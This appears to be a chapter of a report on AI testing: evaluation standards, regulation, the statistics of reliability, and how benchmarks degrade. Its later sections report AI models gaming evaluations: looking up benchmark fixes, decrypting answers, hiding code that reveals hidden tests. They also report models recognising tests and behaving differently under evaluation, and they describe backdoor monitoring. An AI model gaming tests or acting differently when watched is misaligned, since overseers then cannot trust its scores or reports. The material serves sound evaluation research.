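An official pass would need an agreed standard, and NIST has been working on one for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). NIST's *Outline* (2025) treats evaluation as the broadest of these terms and defines it as finding out, by a documented method, how far something meets stated criteria. Verification and validation are evaluations with particular goals. Testing is one way to evaluate, and it requires a measurable characteristic and a repeatable procedure. Counting the right answers to a fixed set of questions is therefore a test, while interviewing users is another kind of evaluation.

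These definitions would help a buyer interpret a vendor's claims. A vendor can verify that its system meets a written specification without knowing the buyer, but to validate the system it must know what the buyer wants it for. A vendor that advertises a "validated" contract summariser should therefore be able to say which contracts and readers it was validated for.

NIST does not plan to set pass marks or recommend particular methods, because it thinks the field is changing too fast. It also warns that many results will be probabilities and that evaluations are usually valid only for a limited time, since systems and their surroundings change. These are good reasons for caution, but without pass marks, a vendor could follow the finished standard and still have a poor product.

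NIST's text is also at an early stage. NIST invited comments on the outline until September 2025 and planned to write a full draft, then give it to INCITS/AI, the private committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. That committee could propose the draft to the international bodies ISO and IEC, where NIST would have no more influence than an ordinary contributor.

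ISO and IEC already have a series on testing AI, numbered 42119. Part 2, published in 2025, explains how to apply their older software testing standards to AI systems. Other parts cover verification and validation, and red teaming. NIST wants its own standard to be a general framework that such documents fit into.

The European standards body ETSI goes into more technical detail. ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence; Security Testing of AI* (2024) describes ways to generate attacks, rules for judging outputs and criteria for deciding when to stop testing. It covers some attacks that need full knowledge of the model and others that need none. A laboratory could use it as a catalogue of methods, though it has three limits:

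- It stops at the learned component and leaves the test of the complete system to others.
- It gives a lot of room to neuron coverage, the measure that several researchers have found to have little to do with a model's faults. Its own bibliography includes a paper on the weak link between coverage and robustness.
- Most of its attacks are designed for classifiers, and it has no section on hijacked agents.

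ETSI also states in a disclaimer that it doesn't guarantee that the report is accurate or sufficient, or that it conforms to any law. A company that follows the report fully therefore learns from it but gains no legal protection.

The US Defense Department's 2025 guidebook on AI-enabled systems is guidance too. It helps military test staff plan their work during development, but programme managers still decide what evidence is enough for their system.

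### Where tests have legal force

Contracts can make an otherwise voluntary test compulsory for vendors who want the business. According to FedScoop, GSA has drafted a clause that would give the government the right to evaluate the AI systems it buys for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". Testing through contracts carries a danger because the buyer decides what to test, and, as the last item shows, a government can look for political opinions as well as faults.

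The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as a program that ranks job applicants, to test it before putting it on the market. The provider sets the measures and thresholds before testing. The thresholds must suit the system's purpose, but the Act doesn't give numbers. For most such uses, the provider also assesses its own compliance. AI in products such as medical devices usually has to go through the outside assessment that product law already requires.

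These duties were to begin in August 2026. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety laws. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have a separate duty to evaluate and adversarially test them.

Standards matter more under this law than in the United States. If a provider follows a European standard that the Commission has officially recognised for the purpose, authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. ETSI's report, the ISO/IEC series and results from the EU's testing facilities don't create this presumption by themselves, though a provider can include the test results in the evidence for its own assessment.

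China goes further by setting numerical pass marks. Companies that offer generative AI to the public must pass a security assessment if the service could influence public opinion. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee tells them to keep at least 2,000 test questions and test the model on a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. On separate questions, the model must refuse at least 95% of those it should refuse and at most 5% of those it should answer.

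This is a real pass mark, and the limit on unnecessary refusals stops a useless model from passing. But "acceptable" includes political acceptability, so a pass reflects the government's views as much as the system's reliability.

### Should testing be compulsory?

Supporters of voluntary testing point out that testing depends on developers' cooperation. Developers now give CAISI unreleased models, often without safeguards, but a company that feared a ban might share only what the law required. David Sacks, a White House adviser, has warned that overzealous testing, whoever runs it, could slow the release of new models.

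A better argument is that the tests aren't ready. If a 2024 law had set a limit on successful hijackings, measured with the attacks then in AgentDojo, the Claude agent that CAISI tested might have passed, although CAISI's new attacks soon succeeded far more often. The developer could have pointed to its official pass, and testers could not have demanded more until the law changed.

One argument for compulsory testing is that developers who expect a bad result have the most reason not to volunteer. A company that hires its own evaluators can also restrict their access or dismiss them. The people harmed may have had no say. Hugging Face, for instance, did not agree to let OpenAI's agents attack its systems.

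The Associated Press compares AI with the car industry, where the government crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and sets national safety standards. The comparison is helpful, but it makes AI testing sound more rigorous than it is, because crash tests have a more stable procedure and a more measurable harm. It also makes car regulation sound stricter than it is, since American carmakers certify their own cars and the government checks a selection of them afterwards.

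A government could require developers of powerful models to submit them for testing, and publish the results with the tests' methods and limits, without setting a compulsory pass mark. Others would still decide, for now, whether to buy or release the models. This would cover developers who avoid voluntary tests, and it would not write today's weak tests into law. Some findings, such as a working attack on a power grid, would have to stay secret. The testers would also need protection from political pressure and much more money than CAISI's $10 million a year.

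## How much reliability can passed tests show?

A system that passes every test may still fail in use, because its failures may be too rare for the tests to catch. If a road-sign classifier reads 1,000 randomly chosen photographs without a mistake, testers can say with 95% confidence only that it misreads fewer than about 3 in 1,000. Even this claim depends on conditions that tests of AI often violate.

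### A run without failures

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing each test, and no result affects another. Its chance of passing n tests in a row is

(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>

A system that fails 1% of tests has a 37% chance of passing 100 of them, so 100 passes are poor evidence that it is any better than that. Its chance of passing 300 is only 4.9%. At 95% confidence, testers rule out every failure rate that would have made a clean run less than 5% likely. The limit is the rate at which the chance is exactly 5%:

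(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 tests without a failure, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,956.

Allowing one failure raises the number of tests needed from 2,995 to 4,742, and allowing two raises it to 6,294. Testers have to decide before they start how many failures to allow. Suppose they plan 2,995 tests, see one failure, and continue to 4,742 in the hope of seeing no more. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 can then pass either with no failures in 2,995 tests or with one in 4,742, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

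The 95% describes the procedure, not any particular product. If 100 vendors submitted classifiers that each misread 1 photograph in 1,000, about five would pass. The procedure can also reject good products. A classifier that misreads 1 photograph in 2,000 has half the allowed error rate, but only a 22% chance of reading all 2,995 photographs correctly. One with a tenth of the allowed error rate has a 74% chance.

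### Tests that resemble one another

It is cheap to turn 300 photographs into 3,000 tests by making ten versions of each, with a little more rain or a slightly different angle. But a classifier that reads one version correctly will probably read the other nine correctly too, so they add less evidence than nine new photographs would. Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people in one household, and they use this formula:

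effective number of tests = N / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here N is the number of tests, m is the number in each group, and r is the correlation between results within a group. With 3,000 tests in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 3,000 / 5.5, or about 545. The bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 5.5 in 1,000.

The formula is only a rough guide because it describes the uncertainty of an average, not the chance of a clean run. Testers also can't estimate the correlation from a run without failures, because every result is the same, so they have to take it from earlier tests or a similar system. Counting each group as a single test is safer. Three hundred clean groups show a failure rate just under 1 in 100.

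Asking a language model the same question many times is an extreme case of this. NIST published statistical advice on such repeated tests in February 2026. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which covers the wider population of similar questions.

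Suppose a model always answers 160 of a benchmark's 200 questions correctly and always gets the other 40 wrong. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 80%, and repeating the questions would not change that. But it might get more wrong on a different 200 questions of the same kind. The 95% confidence interval for its generalized accuracy, meaning its accuracy across all questions of that kind, runs from about 74.5% to 85.5%. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy even when there is only weak evidence that their generalized accuracy differs, according to NIST's summary, *New Report*.

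Keller and colleagues suggest using generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other sciences. Like the scale in CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, this method estimates ability and difficulty together. It also separates differences between questions from inconsistent answers to the same question. They tried it on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The language models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were valid. On the table problems, their answers to the same question were more consistent, but their results varied more between questions. Extra test runs would therefore probably be more useful on new table problems than on repeats of the same ones, while repeating questions would be more worthwhile for the arguments.

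The method usually gives a smaller margin of error than a simple average, but it needs more assumptions about the data. It also can't turn a set of exam questions into a fair sample of what users will ask.

### Tests that resemble use

The bound applies only if testers draw their inputs at random from the operational profile, which is the distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use. Suppose a car passes 10% of its road signs at night. If all 2,995 test photographs show signs in daylight, the classifier could pass the test and still misread every sign at night, or one sign in ten overall. A random sample from the profile would include about 300 night photographs. A perfect score would then show that the classifier misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000 signs overall, but it might still misread nearly 1 in 100 at night. The rows of a covering array don't follow the profile, so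 the bound doesn't apply to them.

In *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* (2023), Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms wanted European regulators to require developers to define the profile. Nobody can write down the probability of every possible photograph, so they proposed a written procedure for collecting samples, with details such as the camera's resolution and the regions where the system will be used. The procedure should be clear enough that independent engineers would interpret it the same way. After training ended, testers would follow it to collect new random samples and compare the system's results on them with a minimum based on a risk analysis. They could also take extra samples of dangerous situations if they corrected for this in the calculation.

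One of the three works for TÜV Austria, which sells certification, but the proposal is sound for a product with a narrow use. It is much harder to apply to a general-purpose assistant, because its developer doesn't know in advance what people will ask, and their requests change as they learn what it can do. Results also don't transfer easily from one group of users to another. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even an operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from results in another.

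Deliberate attacks have no profile to sample from, because attackers seek out the inputs that work. So 2,995 failed attacks do not show that fewer than 1 attack in 1,000 will succeed. At most, testers can put an upper bound on the success rate of attacks generated by one defined procedure, such as a program that produces random variations of a known malicious message. That bound would apply only to messages from that program.

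### Testing again after an update

The bound also applies only to the tested version. Retraining can change any of a model's answers, so strictly speaking the count starts again from zero after every update. At ten minutes per output, one person would need about 12 working weeks to judge 2,995 outputs, and the vendor may have issued another update by then.

Testers can save much of this work by giving both versions the same inputs. Wherever the two agree and the old version was right, the new one is right too. Therefore

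new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate of disagreement

Testers can compare an old and a new version on many unlabelled inputs, because finding disagreements doesn't require the right answers. Suppose the old version passed 2,995 tests, so its failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If the two versions then agree on 29,956 other random inputs, their rate of disagreement is below 1 in 10,000. Adding these bounds puts the new version's failure rate below 1.1 in 1,000, but with only 90% confidence, because each bound has a 5% risk of error. Usually the versions will disagree on some inputs, and people then have to judge only those. This works well for road signs, where two labels are either the same or different, but badly for contract summaries, whose wording varies from run to run.

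A system's failure rate can also change while its model stays the same. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter of a study for the US Air Force, mentions dirt building up on a sensor, gradual changes in the landscape, and updates to a sensor's software. Any of these can make the inputs differ from those in the tests. The study says detecting such shifts is a major challenge and that models can't reliably recognise an input unlike anything in their training data.

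The usual remedy is to retrain the model on data from the new conditions. The National Academies' chapter *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023) calls for evaluating the retrained model under both the old and new conditions. Otherwise, testers might confirm that a classifier has learned to read signs in snow but miss that it has become worse at reading them in sunshine.

### Failure rates too low to test

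For some systems, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is far too high. Aviation rules required critical aircraft systems to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, although the figure excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, even at that rate, a single system would have about a 10% chance of at least one catastrophic failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

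They argued that no feasible amount of testing could show such a rate. Imagine an observer who has no prior opinion about a program's failure rate and watches it run for t₀ hours without a failure. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for another t hours without one is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After a system runs for 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance that it will run another 1,000 without one is one half, and the chance that it will run another 9,000 is one tenth. An observer would have to watch it run without a failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of lasting a billion more.

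Butler and Finelli (1993) reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, or one failure every 10 billion hours on average. Testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years.

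Repairing faults as they appear improves reliability more and more slowly, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Later ones take longer to find, and removing them helps less. In data that Littlewood and Strigini give for a military-style command and control system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, perhaps a worse one.

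Butler and Finelli extrapolated from a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to under 0.1% as programmers removed its first few bugs. If the program had kept improving at the same pace, it would have needed 23 repairs to be reliable enough for an aircraft, and finding the last of those bugs would have taken about 340,000 years.

Cars don't need to be as reliable as aircraft controls, but showing that they are reliable enough still takes hundreds of millions of test miles. In the United States, 1.09 people died in crashes per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Using the formula for a run without failures, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in the RAND report *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would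 need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

Real cars would presumably be involved in some deaths, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far the cars would have to drive to measure a death rate like that of human drivers to within 20%. That would require about 96 deaths, which at that rate would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. Google's self-driving cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by then. Companies have since put much larger fleets on the road, so 275 million miles is more achievable than it was. But the calculation assumes that one unchanged system drives the whole distance, and companies keep changing the software.

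A simpler approach is to count something more common than deaths. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, a message to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes, since seat belts and airbags will protect people whoever is driving. He estimated from RAND's graph that about a million miles would be enough. The formula gives about 1.6 million miles for the rate of reported crashes and 0.8 million if unreported crashes are included, so he was roughly right. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars meet the same range and frequency of conditions as human drivers do. Bishop's suggestion also assumes that a self-driving car's crashes are no deadlier than a human driver's, which a million miles of driving couldn't establish.

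### Evidence from elsewhere

Littlewood and Strigini's observer had no prior opinion, but real buyers know something about a product before they test it. If the developer's last ten products were all reliable enough, that should raise a buyer's confidence in the next one. After n such successes in a row, the same kind of analysis gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) that the next product will also be reliable enough. For ten successes this is 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that it is not.

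That is far too high for an aircraft, and the formula is optimistic because it assumes all the products are alike. Nobody has a good measure of how alike two programs are. The assumption is even harder to justify for AI models, since a developer may change both the training data and the training method between models.

Adding a failure-free test to a good record helps only modestly. In another of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, a buyer wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only 1,000. The test adds so little that the buyer essentially has to believe the program is that reliable before testing it. A mathematical proof could in principle justify this belief, but it covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings. That description may be wrong, and a learned component usually has no full description.

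Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted that fast, cheap computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulator and the oracle are right, rather than whether there are enough tests. If an oracle misses 30% of failures at random, 2,995 passes show a failure rate below about 1.4 in 1,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, no number of tests will reveal that kind.

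The simulator also limits how much reliability passed tests can show. A cautious engineer assumes that the system will fail if the simulator has left out something critical. If the chance of such an omission is 1 in 1,000, the engineer can't claim a lower probability of failure than that, even after a billion simulated runs without a failure.

If a system acts rarely, testers can save time by running tests faster than the system would meet the same inputs in use. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year wait falls to 32 years for a system that handles one input an hour, and to 16 days for one that handles one a month. This might work for an emergency shutdown system, if testers could reproduce each emergency that quickly. It would save little time for a flight control system, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

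Monitoring a system in use provides much more evidence than any laboratory can. A thousand copies that run for a year without failing give 8.76 million hours of operation, enough to show a failure rate below one per 2.9 million hours. But the public bears the risk while the evidence comes in, and someone has to notice the failures, which is harder when the failure is a false sentence in a contract summary than when it is a crash. Such a sentence may go unnoticed for years.

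Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could enter service under less demanding requirements if society openly accepted the risk. This seems more honest than the approach they had criticised in aviation, where the rules required an extremely low failure rate but relied on good engineering practice because nobody could measure such a low rate.

Another option is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 article mentions British guidelines for nuclear power, under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants also needed separate safety mechanisms. Testing can show a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, since that takes 29,956 tests without a failure. Some readers thought the article set a similar limit for all software. Littlewood and Strigini rejected this reading in 2011, because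 what testers can show depends on the system and the evidence available.

### From the component to the system

A separate safety mechanism can make a system much more reliable than its weakest part. Suppose a classifier misreads 1 road sign in 100, and the car checks each reading against a map, which catches 19 out of 20 of these errors. The car then acts on a wrong reading only once in 2,000 signs. Testing the classifier alone would overstate the car's error rate by a factor of 20.

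Checking a classifier's output against a map works only if the two seldom fail together. A temporary stop sign at roadworks is missing from the map, and it may also look unlike the signs in the training photographs. Map checks may therefore be weakest where the classifier is most likely to make mistakes.

Software engineers have tried to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program and using the majority output. If each of three programs fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson, with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than they would have if their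 failures were independent.

Some of the programmers made similar mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini give as a second reason that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose two teams that never spoke to each other each write a program that fails on 1% of inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, both programs will fail on 1 input in 10,000. But if all the failures occur among the hardest 2% of inputs, where each program fails half the time, both will fail on a quarter of those, or 1 input in 200.

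Testing the parts separately can't measure how often they fail together, and testing the whole system may not either. If two programs fail together on average once every 10 million hours, a 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of ending without a joint failure.

Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. For example, a camera and a classifier may each pass their own tests, but then the camera's maker releases a software update that sharpens the picture. The new pictures may be better for people but unlike those the classifier was trained on, which can cause it to make mistakes.

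The US Air Force has long tested its systems in two phases. In developmental testing, engineers check whether a system and its parts meet their technical specifications. In operational testing, ordinary crews use the system in conditions as close as possible to combat, to see whether they can carry out their mission with it. A system that passes both can go into service. The National Academies concluded that this division has worked well for most weapons but fails for AI, because a deployed model is certain to meet conditions missing from its training data. They wanted testing to continue in service, with aircraft and other equipment recording what the model receives and how it behaves. In 2023 the Air Force had no standard process for this, and the few AI projects known to the study's committee had added AI to systems already in service.

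Backdoors need a similar approach because nobody can test every possible trigger. The National Academies recommend restricting access to the model and its training data, and adding a monitor that tracks the model's performance in use and responds if it drops. Testers can plant a backdoor themselves, trigger it, and check that the monitor detects the drop.

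## How do shared tests lose their value, and what slows the loss?

A run without errors on 2,995 random photographs shows a low error rate only if the developer has never used those photographs. With a shared test, that becomes less likely every year, because the questions end up in training data and developers adjust their products to their scores. Errors in the questions also matter more as systems improve, and some AI systems now score points without doing the task, or detect that they are being tested. In 2026, OpenAI gave up on two widely used coding tests, the second less than five months after recommending it.

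### Test items in the training data

SWE-bench Verified, one of the public tests that CAISI ran on GLM-5.2, is a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI published in 2024. Each problem is a fault reported in one of 12 public software projects. The model reads the report and changes the code, and a program checks the result with tests that the model wasn't shown. But the original repairs are on the web, where AI companies collect their training data.

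OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment to find out which models had seen the answers. GPT-5, which had the problems and their fixes, questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per problem. Another model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. All three models questioned could sometimes reproduce the fix or the exact wording of the problem, and Gemini once did so from little more than the problem's ID. OpenAI also found evidence that models did better on problems they had seen, but did not estimate how much this raised their scores.

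Testers can put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, into their files so that developers can exclude any document containing it from their training data. This works only if every developer filters for the string and everyone who copies a question copies the string too.

Answers can also reach a model during the test. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web, and its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and discussions of code. According to Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised the test and decrypted its answers. After finding three more answers that the model had obtained in unintended ways, Anthropic lowered the model's score slightly, from 83.97% to 83.73%.

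The effect was much larger on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. Hyrax (2026) reported that Cursor, a company that makes programming tools, examined the problems Claude Opus 4.8 had passed and found that the model had looked up the fix in 63% of them. When Cursor sealed the projects' histories and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The model had looked up fixes for about 55% of all the problems but lost only 14 points, so it could probably have solved most of them itself. A 14-point difference can still easily change a ranking. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, dropped the test because some models had copied solutions this way, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

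### Tuning to repeated scores

A developer can fit a product to a test without ever seeing an answer, because each score gives away a little about the hidden answers. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, showed how far this can go. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden labels, each of them yes or no:

1. An attacker submits many lists of 4,000 random guesses.
2. Most lists get about 2,000 right, but by luck some get 2,030 and others 1,970. He keeps the lists that get at least half right.
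3. For each question, he submits the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list is right slightly more than half the time, and the majority vote adds up these small advantages. The final list gets a good score, although the attacker has learned nothing about the task and would still get only half of any new questions right. With n hidden items and k submissions, the gap between the reported score and the true one can grow in proportion to

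√(k/n)

With 4,000 labels, 250 submissions would raise the attacker's score to about 56%, and 1,000 would raise it to about 61%. Quadrupling the number of submissions roughly doubles the gap above 50%, and the organiser would need four times as many labels to keep the gap from growing. Most of the harm comes from letting developers see scores between submissions. If they wrote all k submissions before seeing any score on the n labels, the largest error would grow only with √(log k / n), which rises very slowly with k.

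Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, reports a new score only if it beats the developer's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. In this invented example the margin is one percentage point:

| Submission | Score on the hidden items | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.2% | 80% |
| 2 | 80.7% | 80% |
| 3 | 78.9% | 80% |
| 4 | 81.4% | 81% |

The developer can't tell that the second submission did slightly better than the third, so he can't exploit such differences. The reported score can rise by a full point at most 100 times, however many submissions he makes. Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error grows at most roughly in proportion to (log k / n)<sup>1/3</sup>. Going from a thousand submissions to a million multiplies √k by about 32 but multiplies this bound by only about 1.26.

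A drawback of the Ladder is that a developer learns nothing about a version that did worse. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) justifies this by assuming that researchers care only whether they have beaten the previous best. The Ladder also has two known weaknesses. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculated that the number of hidden items needed grows with the number of accounts, so a vendor that registers under ten names can learn much more than one that registers once. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) found that the best score alone can reveal too much when the answers are numbers instead of labels. A variant called LadderBoot performed better.

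Ordinary developers seem to do less damage to a shared test than a deliberate attacker does. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The ranking hardly changed because there had been little overfitting. They suggest that people who only check whether a new version is clearly better than their best one are in effect already following the Ladder.

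The Ladder works only if the answers are hidden, though. A company with all of SWE-bench Verified on its own computers can score as many versions of its system as it likes, and no organiser can limit what it learns from the scores.

### Errors in the items

Before publishing SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems, and kept 500. This wasn't enough. For its 2026 audit, OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

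- In 35.5%, the tests required details that the problem didn't mention. One test expected a function called "get_annotation", so a correct repair that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra work. One problem described a single fault, but its tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

The 59.4% figure applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the full set, and the real share may be higher because the engineers didn't review the other 362.

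Such faults matter far more when models pass 80% of the problems than when they pass 30%. A model that passed every other problem and none of the 82 would score 83.6%. In CAISI's tests, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 89.6%. If CAISI used all 500 problems, the model must have passed at least 30 of the faulty ones. It may have inferred what the tests required from the surrounding code, or memorized the original repair. OpenAI found signs of memorization in GPT-5.2. The tests for one problem required a parameter called "edit_only", which the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning mentioned that the project had added a parameter of that name at about that time. A higher score among the top models may therefore partly reflect better memorization of the answers.

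OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited its 731 public problems as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 problems. AI agents then investigated these problems, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of the 731). Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged problem, and they judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the problems were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

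The reviewers didn't check the 445 problems that the filter had passed, so they may have missed some faults. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the whole set that put the share of unsolvable problems at 15% to 24%. The two audits don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI also counted problems whose tests let incomplete repairs pass. The agents found this fault in 4.1% of the set and the engineers in 9.4%.

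### Exploited scoring

In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR got three very different estimates, depending on how it counted the cheating:

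| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, and counting them as successes assumes that it could. Leaving them out avoids both assumptions but removes all the data on several of the longest tasks. METR considers none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement, and all of them depend on METR having noticed the cheating.

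Models differ greatly in how often they cheat on tests. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, measured rates from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The start-up Gray Swan used 25 scenarios of its own and found rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The rates from the two tests aren't comparable, because they depend on which shortcuts are available and how the instructions are worded. Because models differ so much, a ranking by raw scores can put a model that cheats often above a better one. Testers can close each loophole they find, but they then have to retest older models, whose scores came from an easier test.

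### Systems that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during the test than in ordinary use. Researchers measure this recognition in several ways, and the rates they find depend heavily on the method.

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its written reasoning. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) summarises two results from 2025. In up to a third of the runs that tested whether it would scheme against its users, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned that it might be in a test. The rate of such remarks by Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. When Anthropic released Claude Haiku 4.5 in October 2025, it withheld the full results of tests involving blackmail and attempted murder because the model so often recognised the scenarios. Anthropic did not trust the results to represent real behaviour, according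 to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes.

A model's text doesn't always show that it has recognized a test. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic also looked for signs of recognition in the activity inside the network. *Evaluation Awareness*, hugobowne's summary of the results, reports such signs in about 29% of transcripts. Of individual conversation turns, 6.5% showed recognition only inside the network, 0.8% only in the text and 0.3% in both. Reading the text alone would therefore have caught only about one in seven of the turns that showed recognition.

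A third method is to ask models whether a record comes from a test or from real use. Li and colleagues did this with 12 models and a mixture of 746 records. The models' ROC-AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5, and in each of three commercial families the newest model did best. These figures are probably an upper limit on what the models notice without prompting, as long as they answer honestly. The figures also depend on which model produced the records, since every model tested tended to classify conversations with Claude as real use more often than conversations with GPT or Gemini.

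Recognising a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that the models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. Their success depended on the purpose they inferred for the test. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they mistook it for a test of resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they treated the warning as a malicious instruction. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones.

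A small experiment gave the opposite result for another model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single task. Still, testers can't correct a score for the model recognising the test if they don't know whether recognition raises or lowers it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often.

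A test can become obsolete even if nobody leaks it, because newer models may detect a simulation that seemed real to earlier ones. They notice made-up data and tools whose replies contradict each other. Testers can replay real conversations instead, but they usually still have to simulate the tools. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* reports that OpenAI therefore combines fixed tests, monitoring in actual use, and AI agents that search for misbehaviour.

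### Remedies

Most remedies control who sees the test items and for how long. They mainly slow contamination and tuning to the test, and do little to stop a system from exploiting the scoring or recognizing the test.

The strictest protection is to sequester the test data, as in NIST's new programme. The evaluator has to run the model on its own computers, because testing a model that is available only online would send the vendor the questions. The evaluator also has to limit feedback, because Blum and Hardt's attack works even on sequestered data if developers can submit as often as they like and get exact scores. NIST could use the Ladder or allow each company a few submissions a year.

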